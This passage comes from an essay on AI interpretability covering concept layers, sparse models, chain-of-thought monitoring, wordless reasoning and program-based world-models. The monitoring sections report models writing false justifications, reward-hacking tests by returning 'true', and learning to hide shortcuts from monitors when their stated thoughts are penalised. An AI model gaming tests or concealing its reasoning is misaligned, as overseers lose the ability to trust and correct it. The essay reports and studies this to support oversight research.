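Here $\hat k$ is a weighted sum of the vectors for named concepts, $\hat u$ is a similar sum for concepts that the model has found for itself, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The score for a word $y$ is then

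$$\ell_y = \hat k \cdot w_y + \hat u \cdot w_y + \varepsilon \cdot w_y$$

where $w_y$ is the vector for that word. Each part is itself a sum over concepts, so anyone can calculate exactly how much a concept added to the score. The word "brake", for example, might get 3.0 points from a concept for car repairs, 1.2 from an unnamed concept and 0.3 from the remainder. An operator can also turn a concept up or down and change what the model writes.

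In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) called the loss of performance a "fixed tax". They trained models of three sizes, each with and without the concept layer, and the two versions scored almost the same on five standard tests throughout training. The finished Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average score of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing. That gap also reflects less computing and different data, so it probably overstates the loss caused by the concept layer.

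Madsen and colleagues also trained models with amounts of computing that varied a thousandfold and concluded that the penalty doesn't grow with scale, but their evidence for this is less clear than it sounds. Taken literally, their curves imply that models with concepts would eventually overtake models without them. The researchers explain that the smallest models looked unusually bad because the list of concepts took up as much as 89% of their parameters, which made the later improvement look steep. Steerling's loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 predicted from the smaller models.

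Steerling does seem to give up little capability, but it is also much less readable than the sparse models aim to be. Its concept layer contains about 4% of its parameters. The other 96% form an ordinary transformer that determines which concepts are present, and nothing in the design shows how. For example, a reader can learn that the car-repair concept raised the score for "brake", but not why that concept was active.

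Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that over 84% of what determines each word passes through the concept layer, but this counts roughly 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model discovered as well as 33,000 named ones. People would still have to label the discovered concepts afterwards, as they do in any other network.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that a part of a model that predicts a named concept well can also carry other information, so the name may not fully describe it. Madsen and colleagues try to prevent this by sometimes replacing the model's estimate of the concepts with the correct labels during training. A language model compared each concept's name with the words the concept promotes and rated the match 3.77 out of 5 on average, so the names are mostly reasonable but far from exact.

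### Whether the cost is inherent

Alignment researchers have argued about whether designs like these must always reduce capability. One view is that networks perform well because training leaves them free to find the structure of the world. On this view, a constraint reduces capability only where it keeps the network from finding that structure. If designers found a constraint that matched the structure, it would narrow the search and make the model both more capable and more readable.

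Building a known regularity of the data into a network can improve its performance or speed up its training. Convolution improved vision networks by building in a real regularity of images. The two strands of DNA carry the same information in opposite directions, and a researcher who built that symmetry into a DNA model found that it trained far faster. Neither constraint made the networks easy to read, however. Cammarata's report on InceptionV1 comes closer to showing both benefits, because changes meant to improve training also made neurons readable.

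The same people tend to be pessimistic about finding the right constraint by trial and error. Decision trees once looked promising because a single tree is easy to follow, but the accurate version, the random forest, averages many trees and turned out to be hard to read and weak by today's standards. When researchers guess wrong, they can see from the messy result that they were wrong, but they learn little about what to try next. In that case, pushing gently towards sparsity changes almost nothing, and pushing hard ruins performance.

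One researcher who worked on the sparse-weights paper thinks the evidence already rules out the strongest form of this pessimism, that researchers must get nearly everything right before making any progress. Sparse autoencoders rely on a crude guess, that few features are active at once, and still find features that are easier to interpret than neurons. Adding a second crude guess, that few features interact, made circuits much simpler. The first example became less convincing after 2026 studies found neurons about as useful as autoencoder features, but the second doesn't depend on it.

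The same author considers the estimate of 100 to 1,000 times the computing "quite pessimistic", because the team concentrated on getting the method to work and made little effort to make it efficient. The author doubts that sparse training will ever match ordinary training, but thinks the gap could shrink a lot. The author also thinks a readable model one GPT generation behind the best would be very valuable for research.

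Madsen and colleagues' measurements give a rough estimate of how much a hundredfold gap would raise a model's loss. In their ordinary language models, the lowest achievable loss was proportional to $C^{-0.060}$, where $C$ is the amount of computing. Since $100^{-0.060} \approx 0.76$, a model that wastes 99% of its computing would have a loss about 32% higher than one that wastes none. With a thousandfold gap, the loss would be about 51% higher. No company competing on performance would accept either increase, but a government or research institute that wanted a model to study might accept them.

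People also disagree about whether understanding a model would help anyone build a better one. Optimists hope that reading a system at the level of GPT-3 would reveal parts that engineers could build in directly, making training cheaper and the result easier to control. The sparse-weights author doubts that this would bring large efficiency gains and expects ordinary capabilities research to achieve far more for the same effort. Understanding how a model generalises may not help anyone train one faster. Stockfish's readable evaluation, for instance, gave its developers no ideas for improving the network.

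If the optimists are right, there is a dangerous middle period when partial understanding has made models more capable but is not yet good enough to make them safe. Success would also be easy to overlook, because developers would adopt a constraint that improved performance for that reason alone, and people would soon regard it as ordinary engineering, as they do convolution. The designs still called "interpretable" are therefore mostly the ones that reduce capability, which makes the trade-off look more general than it may be.

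## Whether written reasoning makes up for unreadable knowledge

Most leading AI models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Engineers adopted this because it improves the answers, so this kind of transparency came with a gain in capability. The knowledge in the weights remains unreadable, but that may matter less if a system reasons in words that people can follow.

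### Why models write their steps down

A language model produces each token by passing numbers up through its layers, from the first to the last. When it works on a later token, each layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier ones, but a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only as a written token. This limits how many steps a model can take, one after another, before it has to write something. If it can manage $s$ dependent steps per token, a problem with $n$ such steps needs at least

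$$T \ge \frac{n}{s} - 1$$

written tokens before the answer. Suppose the problem is to trace a computer program that changes a variable 1,000 times, with no shortcut. At 10 steps per token, the model must write at least 99 tokens of working. At 20 steps per token, 49 could be enough.

Models also write down steps they don't need to write down. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) distinguish this habit from cases where a model has to write out its steps. Further training could remove the habit without making a model less capable, which is one reason they describe monitoring models through their written reasoning as a fragile opportunity.

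### Readable search, unreadable judgement

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, shows how much a readable record can leave out. It combined a tree search with neural networks. The search tried sequences of moves and replies, which a Go player can read as a list of positions. The networks suggested which moves to try and estimated who was winning in each position. Each estimate was a single number that came from training on a huge number of positions, and nobody could break it down into reasons. A player could see that AlphaGo had rejected a move because it led to a position with an estimated 40% chance of winning, but not why the estimate was 40%.

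Most of AlphaGo's strength came from its networks' judgement. In 2017 DeepMind tested a successor, AlphaGo Zero, without search, having it play whichever move its network rated highest. It scored 3,055 Elo points, close to the 3,144 of the early AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion with search. Search raised AlphaGo Zero's rating to 5,185, a large gain, but it worked by using the same network to evaluate many more positions.

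A programmer could have justified AlphaGo's moves after the fact by selecting a few lines of play that agreed with the network's evaluation. A player might find these lines convincing, but refuting one would not necessarily have changed the evaluation, which never depended on it. If the programmer had instead restricted AlphaGo to moves that such lines could justify, it would have played worse.

Written reasoning in language models has the same two parts. A model that advises a mechanic might write that a tire is worn and that the car therefore needs a new one. Anyone can check that inference, but the judgement that the tire is worn came from the weights. If the model had learned a bad rule, like Lipton's classifier that took anything orange for a basketball, it could reason flawlessly from a false premise. Writing helps by splitting a large judgement into smaller ones that people can compare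 with the facts, though the smallest ones are still as unreadable as AlphaGo's 40%.

### How far the text matches the computation

The text may also misreport the steps. To test this, researchers add a hint to an exam question. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran this test in April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded the models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

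The test, which fails explanations that don't mention the hint, is probably too strict. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026, according to Exame, that a hint can shape the written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the test counted as faithful under other measures.

Written reasoning reveals more on harder tasks. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot repeated an experiment by Scott Emmons and colleagues, using 11 models from six families. The models often followed simple hints without mentioning them, but when they had to do a calculation to use the hint, they wrote the calculation down. The limit on steps per token would lead us to expect this. The result is reassuring about elaborate plans, such as breaking into a well-defended network, but much less so about simple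 misbehaviour, such as deciding not to mention a failed test.

Developers mostly use a second model to read the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) says this can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. But in a simulated security exercise that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules, and it missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI did not explain the difference or say how many records the comparison covered. The monitor may have accepted plausible excuses in the chain of thought.

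### Training text to look innocent

If a chain of thought reveals bad intentions, an obvious response is to penalise them during training. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes a study in which OpenAI tried this. The model sometimes cheated on programming tasks. Once it worked out that the tests checked only whether a function finished successfully, so it wrote one that only returned "true". It often stated such plans openly, even writing "Let's hack". When the researchers penalised these thoughts, the model learned to leave them out and kept cheating.

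A small calculation shows why. Let $r$ be the reward for passing the tests, let $m$ be 1 if the text mentions a shortcut and 0 if it does not, and let $\lambda$ be the penalty. The total reward is

$$R = r - \lambda m$$

Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing and loses 0.8 if it admits to taking a shortcut. If honest work passes 40% of the time and a shortcut always passes, honest work earns 0.4 points on average, a shortcut the model admits to earns 0.2, and one it doesn't mention earns 1, so training favours taking the shortcut and not mentioning it.

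*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes how Google ran into the same problem by accident. In one training run, the company mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcut-taking to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but this does not show that it took fewer, because the share it left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

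OpenAI has also accidentally graded some models' reasoning. It found no clear sign that this made the models harder to monitor, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still tries to avoid such grading because it expects that enough of it would make the written reasoning less revealing.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that a model's written reasoning can come to hide signs of unsafe behavior even when developers train only on final outputs. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start writing safe-looking reasoning too. Because each token depends on the ones before it, safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer reinforces the reasoning. The paper proposes a remedy for each effect.

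Developers can also reward text for being informative, whether or not it looks good. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method based on mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning $c$ tells a reader about the model's output $y$:

$$I(C;Y) = \mathbf{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid c)}{p(y)}\right]$$

If an output has a one in four chance before anyone reads the reasoning and is certain afterwards, the reasoning has supplied 2 bits of information about it. The method doesn't need a monitor, which the model could learn to fool. It made reasoning easier to monitor in three models whose reasoning other training had degraded, and it also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from undamaged models. But the formula alone would give the maximum score to a text that stated the answer without any reasons.

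### Whether models still need to write

Even an honest chain of thought is useful only if models continue to need one. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked at how well models solve problems without writing anything down and how well they control what their written reasoning shows. Better pretraining (the first and largest stage of training, on a vast amount of text) and some changes to the architecture improved unwritten reasoning. Later stages of training could increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

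Pretraining directly rewards unwritten reasoning, because a model has to predict the next token without first writing out any reasoning. If that token is the answer to a sum, or the murderer's name at the end of a detective story, the model can predict it reliably only by working it out inside its layers.

Pretraining also provides most of a model's capability, according to *Perplexity and Intelligence* by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He gives the average loss on the company's main test text as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. That is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1, as if the model were choosing among that many equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that unwritten reasoning improves reliably as perplexity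 falls. If so, the progress that makes models more capable also makes their written reasoning less necessary.

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case so far. *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* (Understanding AI) cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model. On tasks where that model succeeded 10% of the time, Astra would succeed about 49% of the time.

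OpenAI calls both of its measures imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model. According to Inc. Russia, models with more control over their written reasoning were no better at evading monitors in some of the tests. The number of steps per token is also still limited. A higher $s$ reduces the text needed for a long task, but an agent that works for days still has to write a lot, even if each line omits more of its reasoning.

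### Reasoning in internal numbers

Some researchers want models to be able to reason without words. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits. The list of numbers the model computes before choosing might have 4,096 entries of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. Most of those bits are probably useless, but reducing every intermediate result to a single token still looks wasteful.

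One solution is to feed the list straight back into the model as its next input. Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta tried this with GPT-2 in 2024 and called the method Coconut. It scored 97% on a test of logical planning, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning, and took far fewer steps. It did worse than written reasoning on school mathematics, scoring 34% compared with 43%.

A looped transformer is a milder change. It sends each token's numbers through the same layers more than once before the model writes anything. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that runs its 22 blocks of layers twice. It has the depth of a 44-block model but stores the weights of only 22 blocks. It still does about as much computing as a 44-block model and needs as much memory for earlier tokens. Its developers found that a third pass brought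 only small gains and made training slower and less stable.

Measured performance gains are also modest. Raschka describes a 2025 design called Mixture-of-Recursions, in which the model learns how many passes to give each token. When models were trained with equal compute, an ordinary transformer did best at the smallest size. At larger sizes, the looped design often did better, especially when training compute was low, but several results were very close at the highest level of compute. So far, the best-established advantage of looping is that it requires storing fewer weights.

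The two designs carry different risks for transparency. With Coconut, a model could reason at any length without producing a word. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* points out that a looped transformer passes nothing extra from one token to the next, so its hidden reasoning has a limit at each token. Looping raises $s$ in the formula above but leaves the rest unchanged. Raschka thinks a larger ordinary model would have the same effect.

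OpenAI used looping in part of GPT-6 Astra. Kahn (2026) reported this shortly before the model's release, which alarmed some safety researchers. Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in the company's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI also denied that architectural changes had made Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI later found that some such changes improve unwritten reasoning. This doesn't contradict the denial, since the effect in Astra may have been small, but it makes the denial less reassuring about future models.

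### What competition favours

Competition probably favours models that write less, because every token of reasoning uses computing power and makes the user wait. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and that it is easier to monitor but uses more computing power. On a fixed computing budget, gaining readability this way can therefore reduce capability. Looping adds to the pressure to write less because it makes hidden steps cheaper. In the comments under *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the post's author worries more about looping than about ordinary deeper models because extra layers make pretraining slower and more expensive.

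The case for abandoning words altogether is weaker. Coconut's results were mixed. Training such a model is slow, because the computer has to finish each wordless step before it begins the next, whereas it can process all the words of an existing text at once. Engineers also use written reasoning to find out why an agent failed, so a company that gave it up would make its products harder to fix.

A company that made sacrifices to keep its models' reasoning readable would still risk losing customers to rivals that did not. Three former OpenAI safety researchers have therefore called on all frontier companies to avoid changes that make models harder to monitor for as long as safety depends on monitoring. Pachocki has proposed common limits, based partly on perplexity, that developers would not cross until they had, for example, a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Such limits would restrict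 pretraining itself, so companies would give up some capability to keep their models' reasoning in words.

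## Building on programs and explicit models instead

Sparse weights, concept layers and written reasoning all make a neural network easier to follow. But the first conclusion is that a capable AI will be opaque whatever it is made from. Some researchers have therefore tried to build AI without relying on neural networks, mostly from programs and explicit models of the world.

### Restricting how a thing is made

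One reader of Byrnes's 2025 post replied with a rule of thumb from security engineering. To make a complicated thing secure, people should restrict how it is built rather than build it by whatever method works and try to secure it afterwards. Proving things about a program in a well-designed formal language can be fairly easy, and it is much easier than proving anything about a file of machine code from the internet.

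Ordinary software offers good evidence for this rule. Many break-ins exploit memory errors, such as a program reading memory it has already given up. The compiler for the Rust programming language rejects code that could contain such errors, except in sections the programmer marks as unsafe. After Google began writing new Android code in Rust and similar languages, the share of Android's security flaws that came from memory errors fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Nobody had to search the new code for most of these errors, because code containing them wouldn't compile.

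The compiler CompCert has a machine-checked proof that its translations preserve what a program does. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and several ordinary compilers on random programs. They found bugs in all the ordinary compilers, but after about six years of processor time they had found no wrong translations in the parts of CompCert that the proof covers.

The reader who proposed the rule also gave the Collatz conjecture as an example. It says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody had proved the conjecture when the reader wrote. An arbitrary program could contain a puzzle like this, and proving the program safe might then require solving the puzzle. The remedy is to use methods that never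 produce such programs.

Other readers thought the example was poorly chosen. Mathematicians have proved a good deal about the Collatz process, and computers have checked every starting number up to $2^{71}$, well beyond the range of 64-bit numbers. Byrnes still found the reply helpful, and suggested asking instead whether a program contains a backdoor, a hidden way to get into a system. Programmers can easily avoid putting a backdoor in their own code, but have great trouble ruling one out in someone else's machine code. Having the source code helps, but they could still miss one.

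Gradient descent trains a neural network in small steps, and no known safety property survives each step. A better learning method would preserve one throughout training, but engineers would first have to state the property formally. They can do that easily for "this program never reads memory it has released", but not for "this model never helps anyone build a weapon".

A proof about the method also doesn't make its output readable. CompCert's guarantee applies even to a million-line program that nobody has read. Construction can therefore provide some security even if the first conclusion is true, as long as people can define the property that matters.

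### A billion concepts in a known format

Another reader suggested that someone who knew that writing down facts about tires by hand would fail, but not how deep learning would turn out, might have hoped for a more transparent learning algorithm. It would store every concept in a known kind of data structure that did a known job in a known way, "even if there are a billion concepts".

Nobody has read all of the billion transactions in a bank's database, but anyone who knows the columns can find every payment above £10,000 made on a Sunday. Similarly, each concept in an AI might have a record with fields for its broader category, its usual causes, the evidence that points to it and the plans that have used it. An engineer could then list every concept that contributed to a decision, or every plan that relied on a concept connected with weapons, without reading the rest.

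This would weaken premise 4, the claim that people cannot inspect an unlabelled structure of that size, because people can search a structure too large to read through. But the search for weapons works only if some records are already labelled "weapon". Byrnes's causal graph with 175 billion arrows also has a known format, since each arrow means influence, and Byrnes thought that would hardly help. A richer format would help more, but how much more depends on how many of its fields connect to things people can name or measure.

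Training might also put extra information into the fields, as it can with the named concepts in a concept bottleneck. The designer would need a learning algorithm that preserves each field's meaning, and nobody in the discussion claimed to have one.

### MIRI's search for new foundations

Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent several years looking for something of this kind. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2018), announced that the institute was seeking "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" as an alternative to gradient descent, designed from the outset for transparency. Soares thought an AI built on principles like those of existing systems would be too opaque to align in practice. MIRI also wanted to find parts of thinking that could be "very transparent as cognition" without going back to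 hand-written symbols.

MIRI had the very ambitious goal of developing new foundations that would apply as broadly as gradient descent does, but it was not trying to match machine learning on efficiency or ease of use. Soares said that the new algorithms wouldn't be sorting cat pictures any time soon, and MIRI predicted in its announcement that most outsiders would see the work as purely academic. The researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a language popular with mathematicians, and planned to keep the technical details private for the time being.

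A year later MIRI described its progress as steady but its concrete results as disappointing. In December 2020, MIRI (2020) reported that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Soares did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. They stopped partly because they expected powerful AI to arrive before the project, at its current pace, could produce useful results. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory, and a few staff stayed on to try to rescue the project.

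Readers of Yudkowsky's complaint about inscrutable matrices sometimes ask what he would have built instead. This programme is part of the answer, and its failure is some evidence for the first conclusion. How much depends on how likely a small team was to fail even if the goal was achievable. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is an even chance that readable, general foundations exist, and that a team like MIRI's would miss them nine times in ten. After the failure, the chance that they exist is

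$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 47\%$$

which is hardly a change. The failure says more about whether a small team could find such foundations quickly. If one could, it might still fail three times in ten, and the same calculation takes an even chance down to 23%.

The probabilities in this example are invented, but MIRI's secrecy makes it hard to find better ones. Outsiders don't know which designs MIRI tried, how far each one got or what went wrong, so they can't tell whether an idea was refuted or just abandoned, or avoid repeating MIRI's mistakes. MIRI's admission is at least credible, because an organisation that depends on donations has little reason to invent a failure. The effort was also small, as MIRI spent just over $7.4 million in 2020 on everything it did.

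### Learning by searching for programs

Other researchers have published learners that produce something more readable than weights. In program synthesis, the system searches for a short, sometimes probabilistic, program that explains its data. *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning* (Staton, 2025) lists Covid-19 and the Large Hadron Collider among the things people have modelled with probabilistic programs.

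Here is a probabilistic program about tires in photographs:

```
wet = flip(0.5)
looks_black = flip(0.70) if wet else flip(0.96)
```

The command `flip(0.70)` returns true 70% of the time. The program describes a world where half of all roads are wet and mud hides the colour of many tires on wet roads. A general-purpose inference algorithm can work backwards from a tire's appearance to the state of the road. If a tire does not look black, the chance that the road was wet is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.04), or about 88%.

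To learn such a program from data $D$, the system compares candidates by a score, where lower is better:

$$\text{score}(p) = \ell(p) - \log_2 P(D \mid p)$$

The first term is the program's length in bits, and the second measures how badly it predicts the data. Suppose the data are 100 photographs, and tires look black in 35 of the 50 taken on wet roads and 48 of the 50 taken on dry ones. The second term is 56.2 bits for a program that takes account of whether the road is wet, and 65.8 bits for a simpler program that ignores the road and uses `flip(0.83)` throughout. If mentioning the road adds 20 bits to the program's length, that is more than the 9.6 bits it saves, so the learner chooses the simpler program. With 1,000 photographs in the same proportions, the saving is 96 bits, and the learner chooses the program that takes account of wet roads.

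Here a person supplied the names `wet` and `looks_black`, but a learner working from raw pixels might call its variables `v1` and `v2`.

The other difficulty is search. A computer can try every string of 30 bits, because there are only about a billion. But a program of a few lines might take 300 bits, and there are about $10^{90}$ strings of that length, which is too many to try. Practical systems narrow the search by giving the learner building blocks suited to the task.

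Brenden Lake and colleagues built the best-known example in 2015. Their system learned handwritten characters as programs for drawing them. Each program specified the number of strokes, built each stroke from a library of small pen movements, set where it joined the earlier strokes, and added some wobble. The researchers trained the system on 30 alphabets, including recordings of people's pen movements. Given a single example of an unfamiliar character, it picked out the same character from among 20 with an error rate of 3.3%, compared with 4.5% for people and 8% for the best neural network in the comparison.

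A reader could see that the system represented a character as, say, two strokes with the second starting halfway along the first. So within this small domain, the more readable system was also the more capable one. But Lake and colleagues had built in the assumption that characters consist of pen strokes, so the system could not represent a photograph of a tire.

### A billion times more complicated

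Tan Zhi-Xuan, then an MIT doctoral student working on probabilistic programming, defended program synthesis in the comments under Wentworth's 2022 post, writing as xuan. Tan accepted that learned programs often have uninformative variable names, but distinguished reading a model's names from reading its structure, which people can usually follow because they designed the set of programs that the learner may choose from. Besides Lake's characters, Tan cited a 2019 system by Feras Saad and colleagues that describes a series of measurements with a small program. An analyst can tell from the parts the program uses whether the series probably has a steady trend, a repeating cycle or a sudden change.

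Byrnes readily accepted this about small models. But a capable AI would need a program covering the whole world, from the colour of tires to the custom of not wearing white after Labor Day and how to spot when a mathematical inequality will help. Such a program might be a billion times more complicated than Lake's, and Byrnes doubted that people could still read its structure. Labelling its parts might also fail at that scale. Byrnes asked how anyone would attach English labels to the intuitions that the physicist Edward Witten uses in mathematics, or that Martin Luther King Jr. used in writing a speech.

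Another commenter proposed the slogan that any model simple enough to be interpretable is too simple to be useful. Tan replied with three large models that people can read and use, even though no single person understands all of them: the Unity game engine, which simulates physical objects; RenderMan, Pixar's program for calculating how light forms a picture; and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics across the world. Byrnes conceded that the slogan was an exaggeration and amended it to say that such models are too simple for artificial general intelligence.

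However, people wrote all three of Tan's models and chose the names in them. Tan acknowledged that program synthesis was only beginning to reproduce this human ability, but thought deep learning alone was unlikely to produce models that were both useful and readable.

The examples also stay readable because they need only a few rules, which may not be true of everything an AI has to know. An epidemic simulator applies the same few rules about infection and travel to thousands of places, and most of it is tables of population and flights. A game engine can simulate how a tire rolls, but an artist has to specify that the tire is black. If most knowledge consists of a few mechanisms and a great deal of data, a program covering the world could be enormous and still readable. But in most of Byrnes's examples, each custom or knack needs its own rule and exceptions.

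Commenters also disagreed about how much shorter such a program would be than a neural network. One commenter on *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* expected flexible probabilistic programs to need about as many parameters as deep learning does. In this commenter's view, a model can be much smaller only if its makers already understand the process well, as physicists often do, or if the data are so noisy that there is little to extract. Another commenter imagined a network converted into a graph of a billion nodes, each with an accurate description a few paragraphs long, and guessed that this would provide 1 to 5 of the 1,000 units of progress needed to trust the system with critical decisions.

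Most of these people agreed that programs would be somewhat easier to read than networks of the same ability. Byrnes said so explicitly, but found this alarming because people might be unable to understand even the programs.

Part of the naming problem has since become easier. In 2023 Gabriel Grand and colleagues worked with a system that creates reusable functions as it solves problems, and had a language model give each function a readable name and a description. This also improved performance, because the language model that wrote later programs could use functions better when they had readable names and descriptions. But the method was tested only on small tasks, such as editing text and drawing simple pictures, and nobody has tried it on Witten's intuitions.

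The MIT group where Tan worked wants to scale up its approach as others have scaled up neural networks. ProbComp (2026) describes probabilistic programs in which engineers write one part, another part is learned from data, and software writes the rest from instructions in ordinary language. The group says such programs can report what knowledge they have, what they lack and why. This is a plan, and answering Byrnes would take a program that covers far more of the world than any published so far.

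### World-models that language models write as code

Language models have removed much of the search problem, because they propose plausible programs instead of trying strings at random. Some researchers use them to write code world-models, which are programs that take an environment's current state and an action and return the next state. A planner can test actions in such a program before taking them.

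Nicola Dainese and colleagues tested this in 2024 on 18 standard environments for training AI agents. Programs written by GPT-4 Turbo correctly predicted about 91% of changes in environments with a short list of possible actions, such as driving a taxi around a small grid, but only about 40% in environments where the agent applies continuous forces to a simulated body. The first kind has short rules, while the second depends on the details of a physics engine.

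In a study reported in October 2025, Google DeepMind researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game and some sample play, and it wrote a Python program that listed the legal moves and worked out what each would do. An ordinary tree search then used the program to choose moves. This method matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly in 9 of 10 games, four of which the researchers had invented for the study. A person can read the program and check it against the rules, which nobody can do with the representation of the rules in Gemini's weights.

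But someone had already written those rules in English. A system called PoE-World (2025) had to discover them by watching a few minutes of the video games *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge*. It builds a world-model from many small programs, each of which predicts one kind of event, such as the ball bouncing off a paddle. It then combines their predictions:

$$P(s' \mid s, a) \propto \prod_i P_i(s' \mid s, a)^{w_i}$$

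Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action and $s'$ the next state, and the weight $w_i$ measures how far to trust program $i$. A reader can inspect each small program separately, and adding another does not require rewriting the rest. However, the system relied on other software to turn the pixels on the screen into a list of objects and their positions.

That division of labour recurs throughout this work. A reader of Byrnes's post argued that it is unavoidable, because images and sounds arrive as huge sets of numbers, the system has to weigh many pieces of evidence at once, and the answer has to be a probability. The reader concluded that anything that does this well will be much like a giant matrix. The history of computer vision fits this view. If the reader is right, a hybrid system would have an unreadable part that outputs "tire, muddy" and a readable part that reasons from that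 output.

Code can also be too rigid for knowledge that starts out in symbols. ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles that require the solver to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Jeremy Berman led one of its rankings in 2024 by having a language model write and improve Python programs. In September 2025 he took the lead again after switching from Python to instructions in plain English, scoring 79.6% on the first version of the test and 29.4% on the harder second version. He found that many of the rules were easy to describe in English but awkward to write as code. English is readable too, but only a language model can carry out the instructions, and that model is an opaque network.

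Designers who push a learner towards programs face the same dilemma as those who push it towards sparsity. *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology* considers whether a search for symbolic programs should be allowed to plug in small neural networks where it needs them. If it is, the unreadable content can move into those networks, but the author expects the system to be crippled without them. The author allows that careful experiment might find a useful middle course.

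### Explicit models and proofs of safety

Thane Ruthenis, an independent alignment researcher, thinks the right learning method could avoid this compromise. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* (September 2025) proposes looking for an algorithm that builds a symbolic model of the world by itself, with high-level concepts resting on lower-level ones. Unlike in Cyc, the algorithm would find the concepts. The model would be "standalone", meaning it would not be part of an agent with aims of its own, so people could consult it without having to trust it. The proposal assumes that the world has a natural layered structure that the right algorithm would recover and people would recognise, which is close to Wentworth's hypothesis about natural abstractions. It is still a research agenda, and the main test will be whether anyone can make the algorithm work.

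Other researchers want to use explicit world-models to prove claims about what an AI will do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, describes a design with three components. A world-model predicts the effects of an AI's actions, a specification defines which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI will avoid them. The AI that proposes the actions can be opaque, because no action goes ahead without such a proof.

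The guarantee can be no better than the world-model. Suppose the verifier proves that, according to the model, the chance of harm is at most $\varepsilon$. If the model misjudges the probability of an outcome by at most $\delta$, then

$$P_{\text{real}}(\text{harm}) \le \varepsilon + \delta$$

If a proof puts the risk at one in a million but the world-model it relies on may be off by one in a hundred, the proof only guarantees that the risk is below about one in a hundred. Dalrymple and colleagues allow the model to give a range of possibilities instead of a single forecast, so the range can be wider where less is known. If the range is too wide, though, the verifier will reject nearly every useful action.

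Andrew Dickson made this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that mathematicians can prove things about symbols, but proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require a far better model of the human body than biologists have. This makes Byrnes's difficulty harder to overcome, because the world-model must be accurate as well as readable, and must cover whatever the AI might affect.

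Some of these researchers hope to extract readable models from trained networks. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro suggested in 2023 that AI could extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as code that a verifier can check. In 2024, Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues tried this on 62 simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers. They trained a small network on each task and tried to convert it automatically into a Python program. This worked for 32 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 could not solve by writing the program directly. The tasks all have short, exact solutions, unlike the task of writing down knowledge about tires.

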